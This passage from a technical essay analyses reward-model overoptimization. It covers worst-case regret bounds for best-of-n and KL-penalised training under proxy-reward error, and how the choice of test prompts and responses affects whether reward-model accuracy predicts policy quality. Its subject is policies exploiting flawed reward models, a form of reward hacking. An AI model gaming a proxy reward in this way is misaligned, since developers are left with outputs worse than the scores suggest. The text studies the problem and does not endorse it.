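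Because the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested had light tails, Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why the gold reward fell. Gao and colleagues similarly interpret the $\alpha$ in their curves as partly reflecting regressional Goodhart and the $\beta$ as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. If that is right, accuracy on ordinary responses should help predict how fast the gold reward rises at first, but should be much less useful for predicting when it starts to fall.

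## How much regret a given accuracy allows at worst

Under the normal-noise formula, a proxy with 90% accuracy has an NDR of 0.95. But a developer who knows only a proxy's accuracy doesn't know whether its errors resemble normal noise. Without that assumption, a worst-case bound gives the largest regret that any pattern of errors could cause at the same accuracy.

### Two proxies with 90.5% accuracy

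Suppose all the responses the base policy might write to a prompt are ranked from lowest to highest gold reward, with no ties. Proxy A keeps this order except that it moves the worst 5% of responses to the top. Proxy B shuffles the worst 43.6% and makes no other mistakes.

Proxy A misorders a pair when exactly one of the two responses belongs to the worst 5%, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of all pairs. Proxy B misorders half of the pairs in which both responses belong to the worst 43.6%, which is 0.436² / 2 = 9.5% of all pairs. Both proxies therefore have an accuracy of 90.5%, and the normal-noise formula would give both an NDR of 0.96.

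| n | A returns one of the worst 5% | Win rate, A | Win rate, B | Win rate, gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 19% | 66.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 56% | 43.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With Proxy A, one sample from the worst 5% is enough to spoil the result, and the chance of drawing at least one is $1 - 0.95^n$. Proxy B can do harm only if all n samples come from the worst 43.6%, which happens for about two in a million prompts when n = 16.

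Proxy A also reproduces the overoptimization curve. Its win rate against the base policy peaks at n = 4 and is below 50% from n = 13 onward. If the gold reward of a response is its percentile, the NDR at n = 16 is −0.16 for Proxy A and 1.00 for Proxy B.

### A bound for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block prove a limit on how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the pairwise error on pairs drawn from the base policy $\pi_0$. (If one of the two rewards has a tie and the other doesn't, the pair counts as half an error.) For any comparator policy $\pi^*$, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most of the order of

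$$n\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the regret caused by the proxy's errors. The second, the coverage term, is the regret best-of-n incurs because the base policy rarely generates the responses that the comparator tends to generate.

The proof starts from the fact that best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. This holds because best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one try.

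If two responses both come from the base policy, the proxy and the gold reward disagree about which is better with probability $\varepsilon$. If one of them comes from best-of-n instead, the probability of disagreement is at most $n\varepsilon$, because selection makes any response at most n times as likely. Best-of-n's win rate against the base policy therefore differs by at most $n\varepsilon$ between the proxy and the gold reward.

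The remaining step compares policies by proxy score. Best-of-n takes the response with the highest proxy score, so no other way of choosing from the same samples can have a higher win rate according to the proxy.

In a regret-based test, the natural comparator is best-of-n with the gold reward, choosing from the same n samples. Sriraman and Block don't treat this case separately, but their argument gives a simpler bound for it. Moving from the gold reward's verdicts to the proxy's costs the comparator at most $n\varepsilon$. By the proxy's verdicts, the comparator does no better than the proxy's own choice. Moving back to the gold reward's verdicts costs at most another $n\varepsilon$. Hence

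$$\text{win-rate regret} \le 2n\varepsilon,$$

with no logarithm and no coverage term.

With 90% accuracy and n = 16, the simple bound is 3.2, and the first term of the general bound is 3.7 before any constant factor. Neither is informative, because win-rate regret can't exceed the comparator's own win rate of n/(n+1), which is always less than 1. At 90% accuracy, the simple bound is below that maximum only for n = 2 and n = 3. To guarantee a regret of at most 10 percentage points, a proxy would need 99.7% accuracy for n = 16, and 99.996% for the n = 1,280 used by Wen and colleagues. The more accurate of the proxies that Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs reached 86.6%.

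A better proof could not tighten this bound much. Suppose Proxy A moved only the worst 0.1% of samples to the top, for an accuracy of 99.8%. At n = 16, its actual regret is 1.5 percentage points and the bound is 6.4, only about four times as high. As long as bad samples are rare, doubling n roughly doubles both the regret and the bound.

The bound is far too pessimistic for Proxy B because it allows every disagreement to become n times as common. Which disagreements become more common depends on which responses the policy gives. In the 90.5% version, Proxy A correctly orders only 45% of pairs of a best-of-16 response and a base-policy response, while Proxy B correctly orders almost 100%.

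### Coverage and the lower bound

The coverage term matters when the comparator isn't best-of-n from the same samples. For any factor $M$, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. For example, a comparator that always picks at random from the best 1% of responses makes each of them 100 times as likely as the base policy does, so $\mathcal{E}_{20}$ is 80% and $\mathcal{E}_{100}$ is zero.

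To handle such a comparator, Sriraman and Block imitate it by rejection sampling. This goes through the n samples in order and accepts each with a probability proportional to how much the comparator favours it, up to the cap $M$. On average it accepts one sample in $M$, so the chance of accepting none is roughly $e^{-n/M}$. Since this imitation also chooses from the n samples, best-of-n does at least as well by the proxy's scores. With the constants from the proof, the full bound is

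$$(M + n)\,\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/M}.$$

A larger n makes it easier to find responses as good as the comparator's, but the proxy's errors can also do more harm. For the comparator that draws from the best 1%, the best trade-off at 99.9% accuracy is n = 161, which guarantees a regret of at most 36 percentage points. At 99.99% accuracy, it is n = 391, which guarantees at most 6 points.

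They also prove a lower bound for every method that works only from base-policy samples and their proxy scores. For any such method and any $\varepsilon$ below one half, there are rewards and a comparator for which the regret is at least on the order of the minimum of $M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M$ over all $M$. In their construction, the gold reward equals the proxy reward except on a small set of responses, which the gold reward rates one point higher. The samples and proxy scores don't reveal which responses are in this set, so they can always build it from responses the method rarely chooses, while the comparator concentrates on it. The regret arises here because the proxy underrates excellent responses, whereas Proxy A overrates bad ones.

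Best-of-n matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, but only if the developer picks the right n. The right n depends on the pairwise error and the coverage, and a developer without the gold reward knows neither exactly.

The developer can remove part of the problem by setting a factor $M$, drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top 1/M by proxy score instead of the top-scoring one. The error term is then of order $M\varepsilon$, however many samples the developer draws. With Proxy A and $M$ = 4, this policy returns one of the worst 5% of responses about 20% of the time and has a win rate of about 72.5%, while ordinary best-of-n with Proxy A never gets above 66.5%. The developer still has to choose $M$ well, because at $M$ = 16 four out of five responses would come from the worst 5%.

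These win rates are all measured against the base policy. If the opponent is another model, Sriraman and Block multiply the error term by the largest ratio, over all responses, of that model's probability to the base policy's. That ratio could be enormous for a much stronger opponent.

### Why expected reward is different

Wen and colleagues' NDR depends on the size of the gold reward, and pairwise error ignores sizes. With best-of-2 the relationship is exact:

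$$\text{regret} = \varepsilon \times \text{average gold gap of the misordered pairs}.$$

Of the five invented pairs at the start, Proxy 1 misordered one with a gap of 0.1 and Proxy 2 misordered one with a gap of 3.0, which is why their regrets differed by a factor of 30 even though their error was the same.

The same thing happens at larger n. Lowering the gold reward of the worst 5% of responses by 1,000 points leaves Proxy A's accuracy at 90.5% and its win rate for n = 16 at 43.1%, but reduces its expected gold reward by about 560 points. Sriraman and Block generalize this result by setting the gold reward after the algorithm has chosen. Their proxy gives the same top score to a whole region of responses, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing within it. They then give a high gold reward to most of that region, but none to the small part the algorithm favours most. They can make the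 pairwise error as small as they like and, by scaling up the gold reward, make the regret as large as they like.

The construction needs rewards without an upper limit. If the gold reward has a limited range, a crude guarantee survives. Best-of-n picks a different response from the one the gold reward would pick only if the proxy misorders at least one of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among the samples. So without ties, the loss is at most

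$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \times \text{range of the gold reward}.$$

For n = 16 and 99.9% accuracy, the worst-case regret is 12% of the gold score range. If the gold scores are roughly normal and span eight standard deviations, that is 0.96 standard deviations, more than half of the 1.77 that best-of-16 can gain.

### Bounds from squared error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a small mean squared difference between proxy and gold reward on the base policy's responses. Unlike accuracy, this measure takes the size of errors into account, and it bounds the loss of expected reward.

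The argument again uses the fact that selection makes a response at most n times as likely. It can therefore increase the mean squared error at most n-fold, and the average error is at most the square root of that. When the comparator is best-of-n with the gold reward from the same samples, the steps used for the win rate give

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{n \times \text{mean squared error}}.$$

Suppose the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is typically off by 0.1. At n = 16, the regret is at most 0.8, so the NDR is at least 0.55. If the errors were normal noise of that size, the proxy would have an accuracy of 97% and an NDR of 0.995. Even this stronger assumption about the size of the errors therefore leaves a wide gap between the worst case and normal noise.

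For a general comparator, Huang and colleagues prove a bound on regret with two terms. One shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the samples cover more good responses, and the other grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ as selection exploits the reward model's errors. With the best n, the regret of best-of-n is on the order of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the root mean squared error, and they construct cases in which best-of-n does no better at any n. Their more elaborate sampling method has regret on the order of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which is the best any method can guarantee. For an error of 0.01, the two rates are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

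Experiments on grade-school maths problems showed the predicted pattern. Best-of-n at first solved more problems than the base policy, but fewer as n kept growing. Sriraman and Block, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, reply that well-tuned best-of-n mostly either beat the elaborate method in those experiments or matched it with fewer samples. They attribute best-of-n's theoretical disadvantage to using expected reward as the goal.

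Squared error also has the practical drawback that it depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on best-of-n. A poor choice of common scale can therefore make a good proxy look bad.

A proxy can have high pairwise accuracy and a large squared error, or the reverse. For example, a proxy that doubles the gold reward has perfect accuracy and a large squared error. Sriraman and Block give an example of the reverse, using a gold reward that is high for a few responses and almost equal for all the rest. Tiny errors in the proxy then scramble the order of the rest. If 10% of responses have the high reward, the pairwise error is at least 20% however small the squared error gets. Best-of-n loses almost no gold reward with this proxy, because the proxy only misorders responses of nearly equal value.

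Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use an error measure that can give large errors extra weight. It ranges from the mean squared error to the square of the single largest error. They apply it to a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses randomly among the n samples but favours high proxy scores. They report that this softening reduces overoptimization, especially with poor proxies.

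### When the best response stands out

The scrambled responses suggest that small errors would rarely change the order of two responses if their gold rewards were far enough apart. If every pair had a gold gap of at least $g$, the proxy could misorder a pair only when its errors on the two responses differed by at least $g$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the pairwise error would be at most $2/g^2$ times the mean squared error. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and a minimum gap of 1, accuracy would be at least 98%.

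Real gaps have no such minimum, but a margin condition can limit how often they are small. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a policy that always gives the response with the highest proxy reward. The condition restricts how often people are nearly indifferent between the best response and another, which implies that the share of prompts on which the best response leads the runner-up by less than $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. The parameter $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the condition rules out nothing, towards 1, where small gaps almost disappear.

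They then bound the regret by a constant times

$$(\text{squared reward error})^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

Leaving out the constant, a squared error of 0.001 allows a regret of at most 0.1 with no margin, 0.03 with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A small error can't change the choice on a prompt with a clear winner, so most of the regret has to come from prompts where the best responses have similar rewards.

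The result concerns squared error, so it doesn't provide a guarantee based on benchmark accuracy. It also fits language models less well than tasks with a short list of possible answers. Among 1,280 sampled responses to an open-ended prompt, the best two will often be nearly equal, so a strong margin condition is unlikely to hold. Confusing those two adds little regret, but a proxy like A, which confuses the best response with the worst, makes errors larger than any realistic margin.

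### Bounds for trained policies

Training can make a response far more than n times as likely, so the factor of n that kept the best-of-n bounds finite no longer applies. For this case, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are some realistic data distributions on which a learned reward can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. This happens because optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that is rare in the data.

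A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$ and every possible response has a probability of at least $p$ in the data. Then no response can have an error above $\varepsilon/p$, because that response alone would raise the average above $\varepsilon$. A policy that always gives the response with the highest proxy reward therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/p$.

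With ten equally likely responses ($p = 0.1$), an average error of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. For a language model, $p$ is tiny. Even if it were one in a billion, which is higher than is realistic for paragraph-length answers, guaranteeing the same limit would require an average error of 0.00000000005. Low enough error ensures low regret, but for language models the required error is far below anything a developer could reach or measure.

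Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, which helps explain this. If the proxy's scores span a range of $B$, full optimisation can make a response up to $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as under $\pi_0$. This factor takes the place of n. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, it is about 22,000, so a win-rate guarantee based on pairwise error would be useless at any realistic accuracy.

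Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the gold reward lost under a KL penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and suppose the optimiser finds the best policy for each reward at the same $\beta$. The two policies are then related by

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{gold}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{gold}}}\!\left[e^{\Delta/\beta}\right]}.$$

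If the proxy overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the factor is 1 and the error causes no regret. If it overrates one response by half a point more than another, the odds of the first over the second rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta$ = 0.5 and 148 at $\beta$ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

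That describes the shift in odds, but not always the loss. In an invented example, 49.5% of the base policy's responses have a gold reward of 0 and 49.5% have a gold reward of 1, and the proxy scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% have a gold reward of 0, but the proxy gives them 1.5. Counting ties as half errors, the proxy's accuracy is 98.5%.

| KL penalty β | Gold reward, optimising gold | Gold reward, optimising proxy | NDR |
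| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.98 |

The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.75 as the penalty falls to a tenth of its initial value. It then levels off, because the gold reward can't go below zero. The proxy's accuracy is the same throughout, but training on it is almost as good as training on the gold reward when the penalty is strong, and worse than not training when the penalty is weak.

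Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss for bounded rewards. At a fixed KL penalty, the loss is at most a constant times the product of the gold reward's standard deviation and the proxy's root mean squared error on base-policy responses. A small squared error therefore guarantees a small loss at that penalty, but the constant can become very large when the penalty is weak.

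A proof based on this bound shows that averaging the scores of $k$ reward models shrinks the gap in gold reward between the policy and the gold-trained policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero for every response, so it doesn't cover models that share a bias.

Training runs also fall short of the optimum these formulas describe. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the effect in a PPO run better than its size.

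### Perfect accuracy and slow training

The bounds so far limit the regret that wrong orderings can cause. With best-of-n, a proxy that orders every pair correctly causes no regret, because it always selects the same response as the gold reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that perfect accuracy does not give the same guarantee for policy gradient training.

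Even a perfectly accurate proxy trains slowly if its scores for the policy's likely responses are close together, because the gradient is then close to zero. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

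$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof also has to show that the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts, because otherwise training could start slowly and then speed up.

In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate proxy but fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate proxy scores one good response far above all the others, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

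They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five of the proxies learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth was the gold reward itself with its score gaps compressed but its order unchanged. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured variance and accuracy on the initial policy's responses:

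| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, which would give an NDR above 1. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner in the proxy runs and sometimes fell.

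After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These results come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance. The results show that accuracy can fail to predict the gain in gold reward, but not how often this happens with the reward models developers use.

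A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and several Pythia and Llama policies. Which reward model raised gold reward the most depended on the policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the gold reward.

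## Choosing the test prompts

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues used the same prompts to measure accuracy and to judge the policies. But a developer's finished policy will answer prompts that no benchmark contains, and these will often be different kinds of prompts.

### What the bound requires

Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, since responses to one prompt never compete with responses to another. The bound on its win-rate regret, $2n\varepsilon$, therefore holds for each prompt $x$ with that prompt's own pairwise error $\varepsilon(x)$. What matters to the developer is the average over the prompts that the policy will receive. Let $Q$ be the distribution of those prompts and $P$ the distribution of prompts in the test set. If no prompt is more than $C$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, then

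$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\le\; 2n\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\varepsilon(x)] \;\le\; 2n\,C\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\varepsilon(x)].$$

The test set measures only the average on the right, so a change of prompts can make the error term up to $C$ times as large as it was in the test. In practice, $C$ has to be worked out for categories of prompts, because the same prompt seldom appears twice.

Suppose a test set is 90% chat and 10% maths, while users send equal amounts of each. Maths is then five times as common in use, so $C$ = 5. Here are two invented proxies:

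| | Uneven proxy | Even proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise error on chat | 1% | 4% |
| Pairwise error on maths | 21% | 4% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 97% | 96% |
| Accuracy on users' prompts | 89% | 96% |

The uneven proxy is one point ahead on the test set but seven points behind in use. For n = 2, the bound on its win-rate regret rises from 12 to 44 percentage points. The bound would increase the full fivefold only if every error were on maths, for example with a 30% error rate on maths and none on chat.

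The problem also arises outside the worst case. If the errors were normally distributed and the gold reward varied equally on all prompts, the uneven proxy would lose about 2% of the achievable gain on the test mix and 10.5% on users' prompts. If the test set had no maths, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Real reward models can be just as uneven. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They average 72.8% and 73.3% respectively on RewardBench 2. But the Qwen-based model scores higher on maths, at 71.6% to 61.7%, and the Llama-based model scores higher on safety, at 89.6% to 79.8%. The benchmark's average weights its six domains equally, and few developers have users whose prompts are split that evenly.

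### Accuracy by category

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts regret better when both are measured on the same category of prompts. They split the RewardBench prompts into chat, hard chat, code, maths and safety, then correlated accuracy in each category with regret in each category. For each category's regret, the table shows the Spearman correlation with accuracy in the same category and the strongest correlation with accuracy in any of the other four.

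| Regret on | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, best other | PPO, same category | PPO, best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (hard chat) | 0.349 | 0.611 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.682 | 0.655 (safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (safety) |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (safety) |
| Maths | 0.610 | 0.343 (hard chat) | 0.145 | 0.313 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (hard chat) | 0.533 | 0.521 (hard chat) |

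Maths is the clearest case for matching under best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts has a correlation of 0.610 with regret on maths, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Accuracy on maths also predicts regret on the other categories fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.56. Regret on maths seems to depend on something that accuracy on the other categories doesn't measure.

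Averaged over all five categories, the best-of-n correlation is 0.65 when the categories match and 0.52 when they don't. Leaving out regret on maths cuts the advantage of matching from 0.13 to 0.08.

Chat and safety are exceptions to the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary chat is the worst of the five predictors of regret on ordinary chat, and accuracy on hard chat is a much better one. Accuracy on hard chat also predicts regret on safety slightly better than safety accuracy does. Accuracy on ordinary chat may just be a noisy measurement. When Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 64 test sets with freshly sampled responses, the correlations for chat accuracy varied the most, as they would if there were few chat prompts.

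(With only ten reward models, the gap of 0.018 for safety means nothing.)

The pattern largely fails under PPO. The average correlation is 0.41 for matching categories and 0.38 for the rest. Accuracy on maths is the worst predictor of regret on maths, with a correlation of 0.145, and accuracy on safety is the best predictor of regret in every category except code.

Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO. This is plausible, because training on a chat prompt changes the same weights that the policy uses for maths, but they didn't test it. One could test it by training a separate policy on each category. If they are right, accuracy on maths should then predict the regret of the policy trained only on maths.

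Noise could also explain why no category's accuracy predicts PPO regret on maths better than 0.313. If training on the gold reward barely improved the maths answers, the NDRs would be noisy because their denominators would be small and unstable. The average gains by category would show whether this happened.

The experiment probably understates how much categories matter for the reward models on a leaderboard. Randomly flipped labels should damage every category about equally, so a reward model that is good at chat will tend to be good at maths too. The Llama-based and Qwen-based models of Malik and colleagues don't follow this pattern.

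### Rewriting the prompts

A test set can match the categories that users need and still contain different prompts. To test whether this matters, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite increasing shares of the test prompts, but still evaluated the policies on the originals. In one version they asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the prompts, and in the other to write new prompts in the same category.

Rewriting prompts had little effect on the correlation between accuracy and regret under best-of-n, but under PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. A difference between paraphrases and new prompts would show whether a prompt's wording or its content matters, but Wen and colleagues don't discuss one.

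The PPO result is odd given the results by category. If accuracy on safety prompts predicts regret on chat better than accuracy on chat does, it is hard to see why a paraphrased chat prompt would be worse than the original.

The rewriting instructions may explain the lower correlation. Both required GPT-4o to turn any safety-related prompt into a safe one, so even the "paraphrases" of harmful requests had a new meaning. The more prompts GPT-4o rewrote, the fewer harmful requests remained in the test set. Under PPO, safety accuracy was the best predictor for four of the five categories, so losing those prompts could have lowered the correlation by itself. Under best-of-n, hard chat was about as informative as safety, so the loss would matter less. Repeating the experiment with the safety prompts unchanged would settle this without requiring new policies.

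Malik and colleagues provide independent evidence that the exact prompts aren't important for best-of-n. About 70% of the prompts in their benchmark, RewardBench 2, are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and they checked that none of its prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. The average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average task score, although the benchmark and the tasks had no prompts in common. The correlation is this high partly because the reward models varied so widely.

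The category mattered there too. The maths part of the benchmark predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well. The factuality part had the highest correlation with the overall average, and Malik and colleagues say this is because spotting errors is useful in many domains.

Their PPO runs point to another mismatch, between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the policy. Results dropped significantly when a reward model trained only on the Skywork preference data scored responses to prompts from the Tulu preference data. The prompts may not be the whole cause, because the two datasets also differ in their responses and in how their preferences were chosen. A benchmark score can't reveal this mismatch, because the mismatch depends on the policy's training prompts.

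### Training prompts against a benchmark

Shang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test set a developer is most likely to have. They measured the accuracy of their 13 public reward models once on the prompts used to train the policies and once on RewardBench 2. The gold reward relabelled the preferences in both, so wrong labels can't explain a difference. The gains and accuracies listed in their appendix give these figures:

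| Policy | Spearman, training prompts | Spearman, RewardBench 2 | Selection regret, training prompts | Selection regret, RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.11 | −0.40 | 18% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.89 | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 6% |

Accuracy on the training prompts did better for all four policies by both measures, but it still didn't do well. The reward model with the median gain would have had a selection regret of 26%, 15%, 16% and 2%, so picking the most accurate model was no better than picking the median one. The top scorer on RewardBench 2 was worse than the median for every policy, and for OLMo it gave the smallest gain of all 13 reward models.

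With 13 reward models, most of these correlations are too imprecise to tell apart. The exception is OLMo's correlation of −0.89, which has a 95% interval of about −0.97 to −0.66. For that policy, higher scores on RewardBench 2 went with smaller gains, though the gains only ranged from 0.21 to 0.28.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, complicates the comparison. Training on it lowered the gold reward by 1.95 for the smaller Llama policy and by 0.97 for the Qwen policy, while training on every other reward model raised it. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, sixth best of the 13, which did not indicate a problem. But it scored 46.7% on RewardBench 2, second worst. A developer who used the benchmark only to rule out poor candidates would have avoided both drops.

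Spearman correlations don't show this because they treat a collapse like any other last place. Pearson correlations give a collapse much more weight, and by that measure RewardBench 2 looks better than the training prompts for the smaller Llama policy, at about 0.5 against −0.1. But the same reward model also produced the largest gain for OLMo, so ruling it out would have meant losing that gain.

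Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate reward models on prompts close to those used for training. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it could be, because RewardBench 2 also uses responses from different models and has four responses instead of two for most prompts. Sampling two responses per prompt from the same policy on both sets and comparing the resulting accuracies would isolate the effect of the prompts.

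### Which prompts to use

When the developer knows what users will ask, the best test set for best-of-n is a random sample of users' prompts that the reward model hasn't seen in training. This makes $C$ equal to 1. The evidence on rewriting suggests that other prompts of the same kinds, in the same proportions, would do nearly as well.

A developer who knows only the proportions can reweight the categories of an existing benchmark to match them. For the uneven proxy, half of 99% plus half of 79% gives the correct 89%. The result is less precise than one from a test set that already has the right proportions. With 1,000 test pairs, of which only 100 are maths, the reweighted accuracy has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a test set that is half maths. RewardBench 2 has 183 maths prompts, so an accuracy of 65% on them has a standard error of 3.5 points. A developer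 whose users mostly ask about maths would need more maths prompts than that.

For policy gradient training, the test should also include the prompts used to train the policy, because the reward model's errors on those prompts shape the policy. The evidence for this comes mainly from Shang and colleagues, who found only weak correlations. It also seems sensible to keep a broad benchmark to rule out reward models that score very low, given what happened with InternLM2.

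When the deployment prompts are unknown, the weights in an average over categories are guesses, so it is safer to look at each category separately. If users' prompts within each category resemble the test prompts, the average error can't exceed the error in the worst category, however users mix the tested categories. But some categories are harder than others. The Llama-based and Qwen-based models both score lowest on following precise instructions, at 44.4%, so their worst scores don't help to choose between them.

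A more useful comparison is how far each candidate falls behind the best one in each category. The Llama-based model is 9.9 points behind on maths and 11.2 points behind on questions with several correct answers. The Qwen-based model is 9.8 points behind on safety and 9.3 points behind on staying on topic. The two are nearly tied on this measure, so the developer would have to learn more about the users before choosing.

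## Choosing the response pairs

After choosing the prompts, the researcher has to decide which models will write the responses that the reward models compare, how good those responses should be, and how many to collect for each prompt.

### Which model writes the responses

The bounds for best-of-n use pairwise error on pairs from the base policy, so a developer might expect the policy's own responses to make the best test set. To test this, Wen and colleagues kept the RewardBench prompts, replaced the responses with samples from one model at a time, and drew 64 test sets per model. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR.

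| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses came last for best-of-n and first for PPO. One would expect the reverse, since best-of-n picks from exactly those responses while PPO moves away from them. For best-of-n, the differences between the four models, taken together, are too large to be explained by random variation between test sets. The correlations varied by about 0.04 from one test set to the next, so an average over 64 sets is precise to about 0.005. But every row uses the same ten reward models and the same policies, and the order of the rows might change with ten other reward models. Under PPO, the range from 0.527 to 0.648 is no wider than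 the gap between the two zero-penalty results.

This is consistent with the bounds, because they cover the worst possible proxy, while the experiment averages over ten similar ones. Proxy A, which moved the worst 5% of the base policy's responses to the top, is an example of a proxy the bounds must cover. If Vicuna never wrote such responses, Proxy A could score 100% on Vicuna's pairs and still make best-of-16 worse than the base policy.

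Wen and colleagues' reward models are unlikely to have such a flaw. Random label flips should make a reward model about equally noisy on every model's responses, so pairs from any model will reveal the noise. Measuring a correlation also requires only ranking the proxies correctly, whereas a bound requires the actual size of the error.

Public reward models are more likely to have flaws that show up only on the kinds of responses one policy tends to produce. A benchmark with fixed responses gives a reward model the same score whichever policy it will train, so it can't detect the drop that Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and the policy came from different families. Response pairs from the policy itself might detect it, but nobody has tested this with a synthetic gold reward.

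The reason the original RewardBench pairs did best under best-of-n is less clear. It may be that each pair contains a good response and a bad one, so the gaps in gold reward are probably wider than between two samples from one model. Misordering a pair with a wide gap loses more gold reward, so accuracy on such pairs would track regret more closely. Wen and colleagues didn't compare sources at equal gaps, so this is a guess. The 0.753 also comes from a single test set, so luck could explain part of the lead over Vicuna.

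### Pairs that give the answer away

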